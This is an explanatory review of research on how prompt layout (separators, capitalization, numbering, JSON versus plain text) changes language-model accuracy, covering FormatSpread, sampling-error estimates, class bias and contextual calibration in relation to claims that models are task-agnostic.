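# Prompt-format sensitivity and the claim that language models are task-agnostic

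## What "task-agnostic" claims, and the argument against it

Prompt-format sensitivity is the tendency of a language model to give different answers to the same question when only the layout of the surrounding text changes. Replacing a colon with a dash, capitalizing a label, or numbering the options instead of lettering them can change some of the answers. Critics infer from this that one general model, prompted anew for each job, is less reliable than a model trained for that job, and that calling the general model "task-agnostic" overstates what it can do. Getting from the observation to that conclusion takes several steps, and much depends on what "task-agnostic" originally meant.

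### Models, prompts and answers

*Generative Linguistics, Large Language Models, and the Social Nature of Scientific Success* (Hao, 2025) defines a language model as a function that takes a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words or single characters) and predicts the next one. Training on a body of text sets the numbers inside the function, which are called parameters or weights. To generate text, a program runs the model, appends the predicted token and runs the model again. The model also gives a probability for any continuation.

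Hao explains why a next-token predictor should be able to do tasks such as translation and classification. His example is a sequence that announces the Italian translation of an English sentence and then breaks off at a colon. A model that predicts well will continue with the Italian sentence, because that is what most likely comes next. By the same logic, a good enough predictor can do any task, provided the user finds a prompt (the text that goes into the model) for which predicting the next token requires doing the task. Hao adds that this logic doesn't guarantee good performance. Most of the dispute is about the requirement to find such a prompt.

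A zero-shot prompt contains only an instruction, while a few-shot prompt also includes a few worked examples. Prompting leaves the model's weights unchanged, whereas fine-tuning changes them by training the model further on labelled examples, which are inputs paired with their correct answers. A generic model is one language model that people apply to many tasks by prompting alone, and a task-specific model is one that a developer has fine-tuned on a single task.

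Suppose the task is to sort hotel reviews into positive and negative. One prompt might look like this:

```
Review: The room was small but spotless, and we slept well.
Sentiment (positive or negative):
```

And another like this:

```
REVIEW - The room was small but spotless, and we slept well. || SENTIMENT (positive or negative) -
```

Both layouts have the same words and the same right answer. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, describe such layouts with a small grammar. A field consists of a descriptor ("Review"), a separator (the colon or the dash) and a slot for the text, and spacing joins the fields together. Two formats are equivalent if they have the same structure and descriptors, so that only capitalization, separators, spacing and numbering style can vary. Switching between equivalent formats preserves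 meaning. A careful paraphrase does too, but it changes the wording rather than the format. Much of the literature varies both at once, and findings about paraphrases are only indirect evidence about the effects of formatting.

Evaluators usually get the model's answer in one of two ways. In likelihood scoring, a program computes the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" as continuations of the prompt and picks the more probable one, so the model doesn't have to write anything. The other way is to let the model write and then extract an answer from the output. Sclar and colleagues used both methods, and extracted answers by checking whether the output began with the expected answer. Other programs search for a pattern or use a second language model as a judge. Parseability is the share of outputs from which the scoring program can extract an answer.

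The choice of scoring method matters because it can create apparent sensitivity to prompt format. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Flaw or Artifact?* that likelihood scoring and rigid matching both give wrong results when a model expresses the right answer in an unexpected form. If one prompt format encourages the expected form and another doesn't, the score changes even though the substance of the answers is the same.

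### The claim in the GPT-3 paper

The claim of task-agnostic performance goes back to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper in which OpenAI presented GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters. The standard method at the time was to pre-train a network on a large corpus and then fine-tune it separately for each task. Brown and colleagues granted that this method was already task-agnostic in architecture, since every task used the same network design, but each task still needed its own dataset, typically of thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples. To remove that requirement, they kept one set of weights for all tasks and specified each task in the prompt, with an instruction, some examples, or both. In the few-shot setting, the prompt usually contained 10 to 100 examples, as many as would fit into the model's window of 2,048 tokens.

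Their reasons were partly practical, because there are very many useful language tasks and collecting a large labelled dataset for each is hard. They also observed that people can learn a language task from a short instruction or a couple of examples. Finally, they worried that fine-tuned models could be unreliable. A large model trained on a narrow dataset can learn accidental regularities in it, so that its benchmark score overstates how well it can do the task.

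Brown and colleagues hedged their results, describing few-shot GPT-3 as "sometimes" competitive with the best fine-tuned systems. On TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, it scored 71.2%, against 68.0% for a fine-tuned system that could also look up documents. On WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, it scored 49.4%, no better than guessing, and they tried several phrasings without finding one that worked well. They concluded that very large models "may be an important ingredient" in general language systems. The claim in the abstract is about how a user specifies a task and how much labelled data that takes, not about getting the same score from every prompt layout.

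Nor was the procedure free of choices made for particular tasks. Where a separate development set existed (labelled examples set aside for such decisions), Brown and colleagues tried several numbers of examples on it and kept the best. They adjusted the likelihood scoring too. Long answers tend to have low probabilities simply because they are long, so for most multiple-choice tasks they compared probability per token. For three datasets they used a different ratio:

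P(answer | question) / P(answer | "Answer: ")

The denominator is the probability of the answer after a cue with no question before it, so the ratio discounts answers that would be likely regardless of the question. They chose the ratio for those three because it scored better on the development set.

The paper also contains an early case of a format effect, on LAMBADA, a test in which the model must supply the last word of a passage. Because the passage alone doesn't show that exactly one word should follow, Brown and colleagues recast the items as fill-in-the-blank sentences. With several examples in this format, GPT-3 reached 86.4%, up from 76.2% for the zero-shot version, which used a different format. With a single example, accuracy fell to 72.5%. For the smallest model in the series, the few-shot version lowered performance by almost 20%. The format that helped the largest model therefore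 hurt the smallest, though the comparison changes the number of examples along with the format.

### Four things generality can mean

"General" can mean several things once accuracy depends on format. Suppose A(t, f) is a model's accuracy on task t under format f, and τ is the accuracy that counts as adequate. τ depends on the purpose, and one might set it at the accuracy of a task-specific model. The formats considered are the reasonable ones, roughly those an ordinary user might choose without trying to trip up the model.

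| Sense | What has to hold |
|---|---|
| Breadth | For every task t there is some format f with A(t, f) ≥ τ |
| One interface | There is a single format f with A(t, f) ≥ τ on every task t |
| Average | For every task t, the mean of A(t, f) over the reasonable formats is ≥ τ |
| Worst case | For every task t and every reasonable format f, A(t, f) ≥ τ |

Worst-case generality implies all the others, and each of them implies breadth (a mean can't reach τ unless some format does). One-interface generality and average generality are independent of each other. The following example illustrates this with invented numbers for two tasks and two formats, with τ = 0.80.

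| Model | Task 1, format A | Task 1, format B | Task 2, format A | Task 2, format B | Senses that hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.90 | Breadth |
| Q | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.60 | Breadth, one interface |
| R | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.95 | Breadth, average |
| S | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.80 | All four |

Model P works well for someone who knows the right format for each task, but someone who picks a format at random will get 0.70 from it on average and have good reason to be dissatisfied. Hao's proviso that the user can find a suitable prompt describes the breadth of tasks a model can handle, but doesn't specify who must find the prompt or how much work that takes.

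*State of What Art?* (Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar division for changes of wording. It proposes testing a model on many paraphrases of an instruction, then reporting its best score for developers who will build one fixed prompt into a product and its average score for those who develop the models. A third measure, for platforms with many uses, multiplies the best score by 1 − (best − average), which penalises a model whose best score is far above its average. On a task about rhyming words, for example, the small open models Falcon-Instruct-7b and Vicuna-13b tied for the highest best score, 0.74, but averaged only 0.17 and 0.15, which gives combined scores of roughly 0.32 and 0.30.

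The most common measure of sensitivity is the spread, the difference between a model's highest and lowest accuracy on one task across a set of formats. The spread measures how much accuracy varies, not how high it is. A model that guesses at random under every format has a spread near zero, but it fails all four senses of "task-agnostic" for any useful τ.

Accuracy can also stay level while individual answers change. An item flip is a question that a model answers correctly under one format and wrongly under another. A model with 80% accuracy under each of two formats might be right under both on as few as 60% of the questions. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, therefore measure the share of items that a model solves in at least one of four versions and the share that it solves in all four. The open model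 GLM4-9B solved only 12.08% of items in all four before any further training. However, the four versions are multiple choice, true/false, fill-in-the-blank and open question, which differ in much more than layout.

### The argument in steps

The case against task-agnostic generality runs as follows.

1. A meaning-preserving change of format changes a generic model's predictions.
2. Users can't tell in advance which format is a good one.
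3. Finding out takes labelled data and work, and takes them again for each new task.
4. So a generic model is not a dependable substitute for a task-specific one.
5. So the claim of task-agnostic generality is weaker than it sounds.

Parts of the argument appear in *Position* (Rogers and Luccioni, 2024), which calls prompt sensitivity a new robustness problem. The steps of the argument need different kinds of evidence, and strong evidence for one step may not support the next.

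One can test whether format changes predictions by running the same questions through the same model in several equivalent formats. Sclar and colleagues did this and found differences as large as 76 accuracy points in a 2023 model. A good test also has to separate changed answers from answers that the scoring program could not parse. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) does so by measuring the range of accuracy and the range of parseability separately, over 140,000 outputs from four models. It found that sensitivity differed sharply between models.

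The size of the format effect doesn't show whether users can pick a good format in advance. Sclar and colleagues found only a weak correlation between models in which formats did well, so a short list of recommended formats probably wouldn't solve the problem. *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* (2024) found something similar for paraphrases, with models in the Llama family sharing the same worst prompt 2% of the time. *Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models* (2025) tested existing methods on predicting which prompt variants will work, and they did poorly. A task also may not have a best prompt in any strong sense. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, found that a single template was rarely the best or the worst across all examples of a task, and that the interaction between phrasing and example accounted for 54% of the variability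 per example.

Finding a good prompt takes labelled examples, runs of the model and somebody's time, to be weighed against what fine-tuning would take. Sadrieh describes prompt search as labour-intensive and notes that it starts over with every task. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) points out that nobody can guarantee that a given prompt is the best one for a task and doesn't understate what the model can do, and this remains true even after a long search. But Sclar and colleagues' search over 320 formats on GPT-3.5 cost less than ten dollars per task on average, so the need for a search doesn't by itself show that the search is expensive.

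The substitution claim compares generic models with task-specific ones, while the argument up to that point concerns only the generic model. Showing that a generic model's performance varies with prompt format does not show that a task-specific model's performance is stable. The comparison requires testing both kinds of model on the same tasks, tracking how much labelled data each has used, and testing the fine-tuned model on unfamiliar inputs and layouts as well. Otherwise it leaves out Brown and colleagues' concern about narrow training data.

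The last step depends partly on what "task-agnostic" means. Experiments can show which of the four senses of generality a model satisfies, but not which one people meant when they called it task-agnostic. The word "replacement" poses the same difficulty in *The Illusion of Replacement* (Rezaee, 2026), a review mostly about structured data such as tables and graphs. Rezaee argues that a general-purpose system can still fail a demand of a particular task, and that matching a specialised model's accuracy is different from matching its robustness.

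## How far accuracy moves when only the format changes

Between 2023 and 2025, several groups measured how much a prompt's format changes a model's accuracy. They found changes ranging from a point or two to almost the entire accuracy scale. Much of the disagreement comes from what each group varied, how many test items it used, and whether it reported a typical or an extreme case. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so these results are not a guide to how current models behave.

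### How FormatSpread works

Sclar and colleagues measured the effect with a program called FormatSpread, which takes a task's existing format and breaks it down using their grammar of prompt formats. The grammar includes lists of options, labeled with letters, Arabic numerals or Roman numerals in wrappers such as "(A)", "A." or "[A]". They took the permitted values from commonly used formats, though they admit that a few, such as a double colon, are unusual. They also ruled out awkward combinations. When the options change from A and B to I and II, the instruction and worked examples change too, so the prompt stays coherent.

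The program then draws a random sample of formats equivalent to the original. Testing 320 formats on 1,000 test items each would take 320,000 runs of the model per task. But the spread depends only on the best and worst formats, so testing the ones in between just as thoroughly would be wasteful. Sclar and colleagues therefore treated the search as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler faces many slot machines with unknown odds and must decide which ones to keep playing. Here each format is a machine and each correct answer is a win.

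They used Thompson sampling, a standard method for such problems. For each format, the program keeps a probability distribution over its true accuracy. This is a Beta distribution with mean α/(α + β), where α and β work like counts of right and wrong answers. At the start, β is 5 and α is set so the mean equals the original format's accuracy. If that accuracy is 60%, α is 7.5. In each round, the program draws a random number from each format's distribution, picks the format with the highest draw, and runs the model on a small batch of new items in that format. If 15 of 20 answers are right, α rises to 22.5 and β to 10, and the mean goes from 60% to 69%. Formats that do well get more batches, but a format with few results still has a wide distribution, so it occasionally gets the highest draw.

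After half of its allotted test runs, the program switches to searching for the worst format. It keeps the counts from the first half but now picks the format with the lowest draw each time. It outputs the interval from the lowest to the highest accuracy, and the spread is the width of that interval.

Formats with very different scores can look almost the same. Here are two for a task in which the model reads a short passage and decides whether the stereotype in it concerns gender, profession, race or religion:

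```
passage:<text>
 answer:<label>
```

```
passage <text>
 answer <label>
```

Under likelihood scoring, accuracy was 4.3% with the colons and 82.6% without them. Guessing among four equally common classes would give 25%, so the colons seem to have pushed the model toward wrong answers. But when Sclar and colleagues instead checked the beginning of the model's written output, accuracy was higher with the colons (61.2%) than without them (33.2%).

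Most single edits changed accuracy much less. Sclar and colleagues tried 30 of them on each of 53 tasks, and 11% changed accuracy by at least 5 points under likelihood scoring (24% when they checked the written output). In a separate test on the open model LLaMA-2-7B, the separator and the numbering style had the most individual influence. Capitalization by itself rarely predicted whether a format would do well, though it could matter in combination with other choices.

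Sclar and colleagues also tested whether accuracy kept rising or kept falling over two successive format edits. It did so about a third of the time, as it would if the three accuracies were in random order. This is a reason to sample formats from across the whole space, because improving a format one edit at a time is unlikely to work. However, they estimated each accuracy from only 250 items, and sampling error would also push the result toward one third wherever the real differences were small.

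### The maximum and the median

The 76-point difference comes from LLaMA-2-13B, an open model that Meta released in 2023. In their main experiment, Sclar and colleagues tested two open model families, LLaMA-2 and Falcon, on 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks. They tried 10 random formats per task, with one or five worked examples, and kept the same examples in the same order. The median spread between the best and worst formats was 7.5 points. A fifth of the tasks had a spread of at least 15 points in every LLaMA-2 setting. Larger models, more examples and instruction tuning (further training on following instructions) did not get rid of the effect.

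They then ran the larger search, with 320 formats and 40,000 test runs per task, on two models that were expensive to run.

| Spread over 53 tasks, in accuracy points | LLaMA-2-70B | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 17.1 | 6.4 |
| Mean | 22.1 | 11.0 |
| Exceeded or equalled by a quarter of tasks | 29.2 | 14.8 |
| Maximum | 87.6 | 56.2 |

The columns are only roughly comparable. Sclar and colleagues used likelihood scoring for LLaMA-2-70B but checked the generated text for GPT-3.5, because they couldn't see its full probabilities.

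The maximum spread is the largest across 53 tasks, and each task's spread is the gap between the best and worst of 320 formats, so adding tasks or formats can raise the maximum but not lower it. People quote it because one case is enough to prove that a harmless-looking choice can ruin a result, and a large number is memorable. GPT-3.5's maximum comes from a task with a title, four sentences and two choices, where accuracy was 97% in the best format and 41% in the worst. Sclar and colleagues note that the search had picked a format for this task with special Unicode characters for the Roman numerals, which few people would type. On a comment-classification task, the same model scored 84% in its best format and 83% in its worst.

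The median spread is a better guide to what to expect on a new task. But it still measures the gap between the best and worst formats, and someone who picks a format without testing it will usually land somewhere in between. For LLaMA-2-7B, the standard deviation of accuracy across 500 formats was about 4 points on the median task. The distribution of spreads has a long tail, however, as the gap between the median and the mean shows. A developer with a single application can't average over 53 tasks, and for GPT-3.5, a quarter of the tasks had a spread of about 15 points or more.

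### How much spread chance alone produces

Some spread would appear even if format made no difference at all. Suppose that 10 formats are equally good, with a true accuracy of 80%, and that a tester tries each on 1,000 items. The standard error of each measured accuracy is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0126,

or about 1.3 points. The highest and lowest of 10 independent draws from a normal distribution are on average 3.08 standard deviations apart, so the expected spread is about 3.9 points.

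This assumes that the errors are independent, which they aren't if every format is tested on the same items. An unusually hard set of questions lowers all the scores together without changing the differences between them. The expected spread then depends on how often two formats disagree, meaning that one gets an item right and the other gets it wrong. Two independent formats with 80% accuracy would disagree on 32% of items. If any two formats disagree on only 8%, the expected spread is half as large. The table gives the expected spread in both cases for designs like those in the literature, at 80% accuracy throughout.

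| Formats | Items per format | Expected spread, independent errors | Expected spread, 8% disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 3.9 | 1.9 |
| 320 | 1,000 | 7.3 | 3.7 |
| 10 | 100 | 12.3 | 6.2 |
| 240 | 100 | 22.4 | 11.2 |
| 3,276 | 100 | 28.5 | 14.3 |

GPT-3.5's median spread of 6.4 points over 320 formats falls between the two figures in the second row, so sampling error could account for a good part of its measured sensitivity on a typical task. Sampling error can't account for a good part of LLaMA-2-70B's median spread of 17.1 points, or of any of the maxima.

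Luck can affect which formats the search selects. A budget of 40,000 runs allows an average of only 125 per format, and although Thompson sampling gives more runs to the leading candidates, a format can still come out on top partly because it was tested on easier items. Rerunning the two selected formats on fresh items would correct for this. When Sclar and colleagues compared search methods, they did recompute the spread of the selected formats on all the data, and Thompson sampling came within 1 point of the true spread with 51,200 runs.

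### Formats that suit one model and not another

How well a format works with one model is only weakly correlated with how well it works with another. Sclar and colleagues compared pairs of formats and checked how often the one that did better with one model also did better with another. The order was the same for 57% of pairs between LLaMA-2-7B and LLaMA-2-13B, 56% between LLaMA-2-7B and Falcon-7B, and 61% between Falcon-7B and its instruction-tuned version. Chance would give 50%. These percentages count every pair equally, including near-ties, whose order is mostly noise. Agreement on the formats that lower accuracy substantially could be higher.

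The weak agreement means that changing the format can change which model ranks higher. When one model beat another by at least 2 points under one format, the probability that a different format would reverse the result by at least 2 points was 14%, both for LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-2-70B and for LLaMA-2-7B and Falcon-7B. In 76% of the reversals for the first pair and 47% for the second, both the original result and its reversal were statistically significant on 1,000 items, so sampling error explains only some of them. A benchmark that uses one format for every model can therefore be unfair, because the format may suit one model better than the others.

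Voronov, Wolf and Ryabinin (2024), in *Mind Your Format*, found the same problem with few-shot templates. They tested 21 models on four classification datasets, including SST-2, a set of film reviews labelled by sentiment. Each template has four parts: the text around the input, the text around the label, the separator between input and label, and the separator between examples. Combining the options for each part gives 216 templates for SST-2 and 168 for each of the other datasets. Some options change only the layout, but replacing "label: positive" with "It was positive." also changes the wording.

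The results for each setting come from 10 random templates, each run with three sets of examples. With two examples per prompt, Llama 2 70B averaged 83% on SST-2 with a standard deviation of 14 points, and Falcon 40B averaged 79% with a standard deviation of 17. Since SST-2 has only two classes, an unlucky combination of template and examples could bring a strong model's accuracy close to that of guessing. Part of this variation comes from the examples rather than the template.

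To see whether good templates carry over from one model to another, Voronov and colleagues ranked 30 templates for each model and compared the top tens. They scored each pair of models by dividing the number of templates in both lists by the number in either. A score of 0.5 means that the lists share about 7 of their 10 templates, and two random lists would score about 0.2. Only a few pairs of models exceeded 0.5 on any dataset, and models from the same family did not reliably agree. The best templates also changed when the researchers added examples or switched to another method of computing the answer. In research on prompting, a new method can therefore appear to beat an old one because its inventors happened to test it with a template that suited it.

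They ran each item through five random templates rather than searching for the best one, averaged each label's probability across them, and chose the label with the highest average. On SST-2 this raised Llama 2 70B's accuracy from 83% to 95% and cut the standard deviation from 14 points to 1. The method takes five times as much computation. The improvement suggests that the model's errors under different templates partly cancelled out, and that a single template often failed to show what the model could do.

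### Plain text, Markdown, JSON and YAML

Switching from ordinary paragraphs to JSON, the bracketed notation that programs use to exchange data, is a much bigger change than altering separators or spacing. *Does Prompt Formatting Have Any Impact on LLM Performance?* (He, Rungta and colleagues, 2024) compared plain text, Markdown headings, JSON and YAML, another data notation, on two versions of GPT-3.5 and two of GPT-4. Each layout held the same components (a persona, instructions, examples, a required output form and the user's request). The published prompts for one task also differ slightly in wording, so the comparison doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of format.

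According to the abstract, GPT-3.5-turbo's performance on a code translation task varies by up to 40% with prompt format, but the detailed results show a smaller effect. Translations from Java to C# were scored with BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with a reference translation. The model scored 66.5 with plain text and 78.4 with JSON, a difference of 12 points, or 18% of the lower score. Format had larger effects on this model in other tasks. On HumanEval, a set of 164 Python programming problems, it solved 40.2% with plain text and 59.8% with JSON.

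GPT-4's scores generally varied less across formats than GPT-3.5-turbo's. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, GPT-3.5-turbo ranged from 50.0% to 59.7%, while the two GPT-4 models ranged from 73.9% to 81.2% and from 77.8% to 81.3%. On HumanEval, the newer GPT-4 model varied by 3.7 points, less than the roughly 5.7 points expected by chance with four formats, 164 problems and independent errors. But on code translation from C# to Java, one of the GPT-4 models varied by 15 BLEU points, more than GPT-3.5-turbo did.

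The most dramatic result also came from a GPT-4 model, the older of the two, which solved 76.2% of the HumanEval problems with plain text and 22.0% with JSON. He et al. read the outputs and found that, with JSON, the model usually wrote out its reasoning and then stopped before producing any code. A user would count these unfinished answers as failures, but they don't show that the model had become worse at programming.

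No layout was best for all models. On MMLU, JSON was the best of the four for GPT-3.5-turbo and the worst for both GPT-4 models. He and colleagues also measured how often a model gave identical responses to the same question in two layouts. With Markdown and JSON, GPT-3.5 did so on 16% of MMLU questions. This can hardly refer to the chosen options, since two unrelated test-takers with the model's accuracies in the two layouts would both be right on about 30% of the questions. The comparison probably included the text around the answer, in which case the low figure overstates how often the answer itself changed.

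### Paraphrases and combined changes

The two largest studies varied other things besides format. Mizrahi and colleagues collected about 6.5 million results from 16 open models on two groups of tasks, LMENTRY (simple exercises with words and letters) and a selection of difficult BIG-bench tasks. They had GPT-3.5-Turbo paraphrase the instructions. After checking the paraphrases by hand, they kept about 240 per task for LMENTRY and 175 per task for the harder group. They also used paraphrases by human writers for a third set of tasks and ran a smaller test on four OpenAI models. In total, the study covers 20 models and 39 tasks.

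Mizrahi and colleagues mainly studied wording, but some of their paraphrases differ only in punctuation. When asked for a word without a given letter, the open model Nous-Hermes succeeded 4% of the time if the instruction ended in a full stop and 65% if it ended in a colon. For OpenAI's text-davinci-002, replacing a comma with a colon in a question about rhymes raised accuracy from 8% to 85%. The researchers chose these pairs because the differences were large. They also averaged the effect of each common edit over all the pairs of instructions in which it occurred. On average, changing a full stop to a colon raised Nous-Hermes's accuracy by 7 points, but it changed accuracy by 2 points or less for 12 of the 16 open models. Adding "Q:" had a much larger average effect on some models, lowering Minotaur's accuracy by 61 points, but barely affected several others.

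The samples were small, at 100 items per instruction. The missing-letter exercise may have used even fewer distinct items, because the accuracies in the published examples are all multiples of 1/26, which is what one item per letter of the alphabet would produce. With 240 paraphrases and 100 items, chance alone can produce a spread of 11 to 22 points. A jump from 4% to 65% is well beyond that, but many smaller differences in the data are not.

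Mizrahi and colleagues also measured how consistent the ranking of models is across different instructions. They used Kendall's W, which is 1 if every instruction produces the same ranking and close to 0 if the rankings have nothing in common. It ranged from 0.27 to 0.54 on the LMENTRY tasks and from 0.63 to 0.87 on the harder ones. T0pp, an 11-billion-parameter model, came first of 11 under one paraphrase and ninth under another, but these two paraphrases gave the least similar rankings of the roughly 15,000 possible pairs among some 175 paraphrases for that task. The values of W are better evidence that rankings depend on the instruction, because they take all the paraphrases into account. Human-written paraphrases gave similar results, so the instability wasn't caused by automatic paraphrasing.

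*DOVE* (Habba, Arviv and colleagues, 2025) is the largest of these studies, with a public dataset of 250 million model predictions. It took 100 items from each of 78 multiple-choice datasets and jointly varied the numbering style, the separator between options, the order of the options, the wording of the instruction and the presence of worked examples. The combinations come to more than 6,500 prompts per item. The study ran these on five small open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

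Because the design tests every combination of factors, averaging over all the others isolates the effect of one. For Mistral 7B, the choice of wording made a difference of 8 points on average. Worked examples consistently narrowed the range of scores, but it still exceeded 20 points in the plotted datasets. With thousands of prompts and only 100 items, a range of that size could be largely due to chance.

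Habba and colleagues compared two ways of choosing a prompt from a limited number of test results. One took the prompt with the highest score so far. The other picked the best numbering style, the best separator and so on separately, judging each option by its average score across all the other format choices. The second worked better, and the first became reliable only after tens of millions of results. Luck may also explain this difference. If the highest of thousands of scores owes a lot to a favourable draw of test items, averages should be the safer guide.

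In the study's most striking result, the accuracy of OLMoE, a 7-billion-parameter model, ranged from 1% to 99% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a text. Sampling error can't explain a range that wide, but some of it may reflect a preference for certain answer positions rather than sensitivity to format alone. One of the six option orders always puts the correct answer first, so a model that always picked the first option would score 100% with that order and 0% with any order that always puts the correct answer somewhere else.

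## How format tilts a model toward some answer classes

Class bias is a tendency to favour one answer class whatever the input. A model that always picks the first option is an extreme case. Milder class biases are common and help explain why accuracy changes with format. For example, a new layout can make "positive" more probable for every review, while the model still distinguishes positive reviews from negative ones about as well as before.

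### Three biases in GPT-3

In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) gave an early account of how format tilts a model toward some answers, based on few-shot prompts on GPT-3. They took ten sets of four example film reviews from SST-2 and ran a small version of GPT-3 (2.7 billion parameters) on every ordering of each set. Changing only the order could move accuracy from 54.3%, near guessing, to 93.4%, near the best systems of the time. In one case with just two examples, accuracy was 88.5% with the negative example first and 51.3% with the positive one first. GPT-3 dates from 2020, so these figures are now of historical interest, but the paper's explanation is still relevant.

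Zhao and colleagues traced the instability to three biases. One is majority-label bias, in which the model favors the most common class among the prompt's examples. When most of the examples were positive, GPT-3 mostly answered "Positive", although the test reviews were evenly divided. The same bias explains why one example can be worse than none. On DBPedia, which has 14 topic classes, the small model's accuracy fell from 36.0% with no examples to 25.9% with one, because the model often repeated that example's class.

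Recency bias makes a model favor answers that appear near the end of the prompt. When one negative example followed three positive ones, nearly 90% of the model's predictions were negative, so the last example had more influence than the three before it.

Common-token bias arises because some words are much more frequent than others in the training text, and the model favors them as answers. DBPedia has equal numbers of items in each class, but GPT-3 predicted "book" 11 times as often as "artist". Across the 14 classes, the frequency of a class name on the web had a correlation of 0.67 with how often the model predicted it.

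Zhao and colleagues also kept the examples fixed and tried 15 formats, including dialogues and imitation web pages. Some of these also changed the label words, so they mix format with wording. Under one sentiment prompt, GPT-3 gave nearly every review a high probability of being positive, so many negative reviews were misclassified at the usual cutoff of 50%. Raising the cutoff to 68% gave an accuracy of 94%. The model had separated positive and negative reviews quite well, and most of the errors came from the choice of cutoff.

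### A shift in the log-odds

The log-odds of a class are log(p / (1 − p)), where p is its probability. They are zero at 50%, positive above it and negative below it. In the simplest model of a format effect, the log-odds are a sum of two terms:

log [P(positive | x, f) / P(negative | x, f)] = e(x) + b(f)

Here e(x) is the evidence from the input x, and b(f) is a bias that depends only on the format f. Changing the format shifts the log-odds of every input by the same amount. Inputs with strong evidence keep their label, while those near the decision boundary can switch, all toward the same label.

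If an input contains no evidence, e(x) is zero and the model's answer shows the bias alone. Contextual calibration, the correction that Zhao and colleagues proposed, rests on this idea. They replaced the review with a content-free input such as "N/A". Under a prompt with one positive and one negative example, GPT-3 gave "N/A" a 61.8% probability of being positive, where an unbiased model would give 50%. The correction divides each class probability by the one for the content-free input and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

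corrected P(c | x) ∝ P(c | x) / P(c | "N/A")

Dividing probabilities is the same as subtracting b(f) from the log-odds. The following example uses invented numbers for one review under two formats.

| | Format A | Format B |
|---|---|---|
| P(positive), content-free input | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| P(positive), review | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| Uncorrected answer | positive | negative |
| Positive, after division | 0.60 / 0.70 = 0.857 | 0.35 / 0.45 = 0.778 |
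| Negative, after division | 0.40 / 0.30 = 1.333 | 0.65 / 0.55 = 1.182 |
| Corrected P(positive) | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Corrected answer | negative | negative |

In log-odds, the bias is +0.85 under format A and −0.20 under format B, while the evidence from the review is nearly the same, at −0.44 and −0.42. Any review with evidence between −0.85 and +0.20 is classified as positive under A and negative under B.

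Zhao and colleagues averaged over three content-free inputs: "N/A", an empty string and a placeholder for a masked word. Calibration raised accuracy by up to 30 points. With it, the small GPT-3 sometimes outperformed the uncalibrated 175-billion-parameter version, by as much as 19.3 points. Across the 15 sentiment formats, calibration raised the average accuracy, raised the worst accuracy and reduced the variation. They concluded that calibration reduces but doesn't eliminate the need to tune prompts.

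Later work supports the idea that the changes happen near the boundary. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found that in Qwen 3 and Gemma 4 models, position mostly affected choices between two options that the model valued similarly. That alone doesn't establish a uniform shift, since shifts that varied randomly from input to input would also mostly affect close choices.

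Sadrieh's finding that the best template varies from example to example is compatible with a uniform shift. A shift toward "positive" corrects errors on borderline positive reviews but causes errors on borderline negative ones. The best format therefore depends on the example, even if the log-odds for every example move by the same amount.

### Competition between synonyms

Likelihood scoring is also biased because a model spreads its probability over everything it might write, including answers that are not on the list. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West et al., 2021) gives the example of a question about what a person should use to submerge himself in water, with the options "Coffee cup", "Whirlpool bath", "Cup" and "Puddle". A language model may put most of its probability on "Bathtub", which is a good answer but not an option. That leaves little for "Whirlpool bath", so a more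 common word such as "Puddle" can win. The model is then marked wrong even though its preferred answer differs from the correct option only in wording.

Their correction resembles contextual calibration and is a variant of the ratio that Brown and colleagues used for three datasets in the GPT-3 paper, but the cue in the denominator comes from the domain of the task. For a question about why a bar closed, the cue is just "because". The correction removes the penalty for rare phrasing. On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, it raised the largest GPT-3's accuracy from 33.2% to 58.0%. On the easier questions in ARC, another science test, it lowered accuracy from 73.5% to 63.3%. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that many correct answers there are stock phrases, in which case their high prior probability is useful information.

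To test whether competition was the cause, they reversed a set of cause-and-effect questions. The model scored one fixed sentence after each of several possible openings, so no two phrasings competed. They took the results to show that competition was the main reason raw probability performed poorly, but with raw probability, only four of the eight models scored higher on the reversed questions, while three scored lower and one stayed the same. The reversed sentences were less natural, which may have cancelled part of the gain.

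*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) points out that competition from unlisted text can't change the prediction if the total probability of that text is smaller than the gap between the top two options. If those options have probabilities of 0.55 and 0.35, and unlisted text has 0.10, giving all of that 0.10 to the second option would only raise it to 0.45. If the probabilities were 0.30, 0.20 and 0.50 instead, competition could change the prediction. Layout probably matters here, because printing the options in the prompt should make the model more likely to use their exact words.

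### When calibration fails

Calibration assumes that the content-free input is neutral. On a complaints form, "N/A" usually means that the customer has no complaint, so it is evidence for one of the classes. The estimate of the bias depends on the choice of string even when the string has no obvious meaning. When Zhao and colleagues tested this on SST-2, accuracy was 66.5% without calibration, 69.1% with "the" as the content-free input and 79.4% with "the man." All the strings they tried improved accuracy.

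A second problem arises when the classes are truly unbalanced. Suppose 5% of messages are spam, and a message has features three times as common in spam as in other mail. Its odds of being spam are 3 × 5/95, or about 0.16, which is a probability of 14%. If the model's bias matches the 5% base rate, calibration removes that bias and raises the probability to 75%. But a prompt's bias matches the base rate only by luck, so it makes more sense to calibrate first and then multiply the calibrated probabilities by the known class shares.

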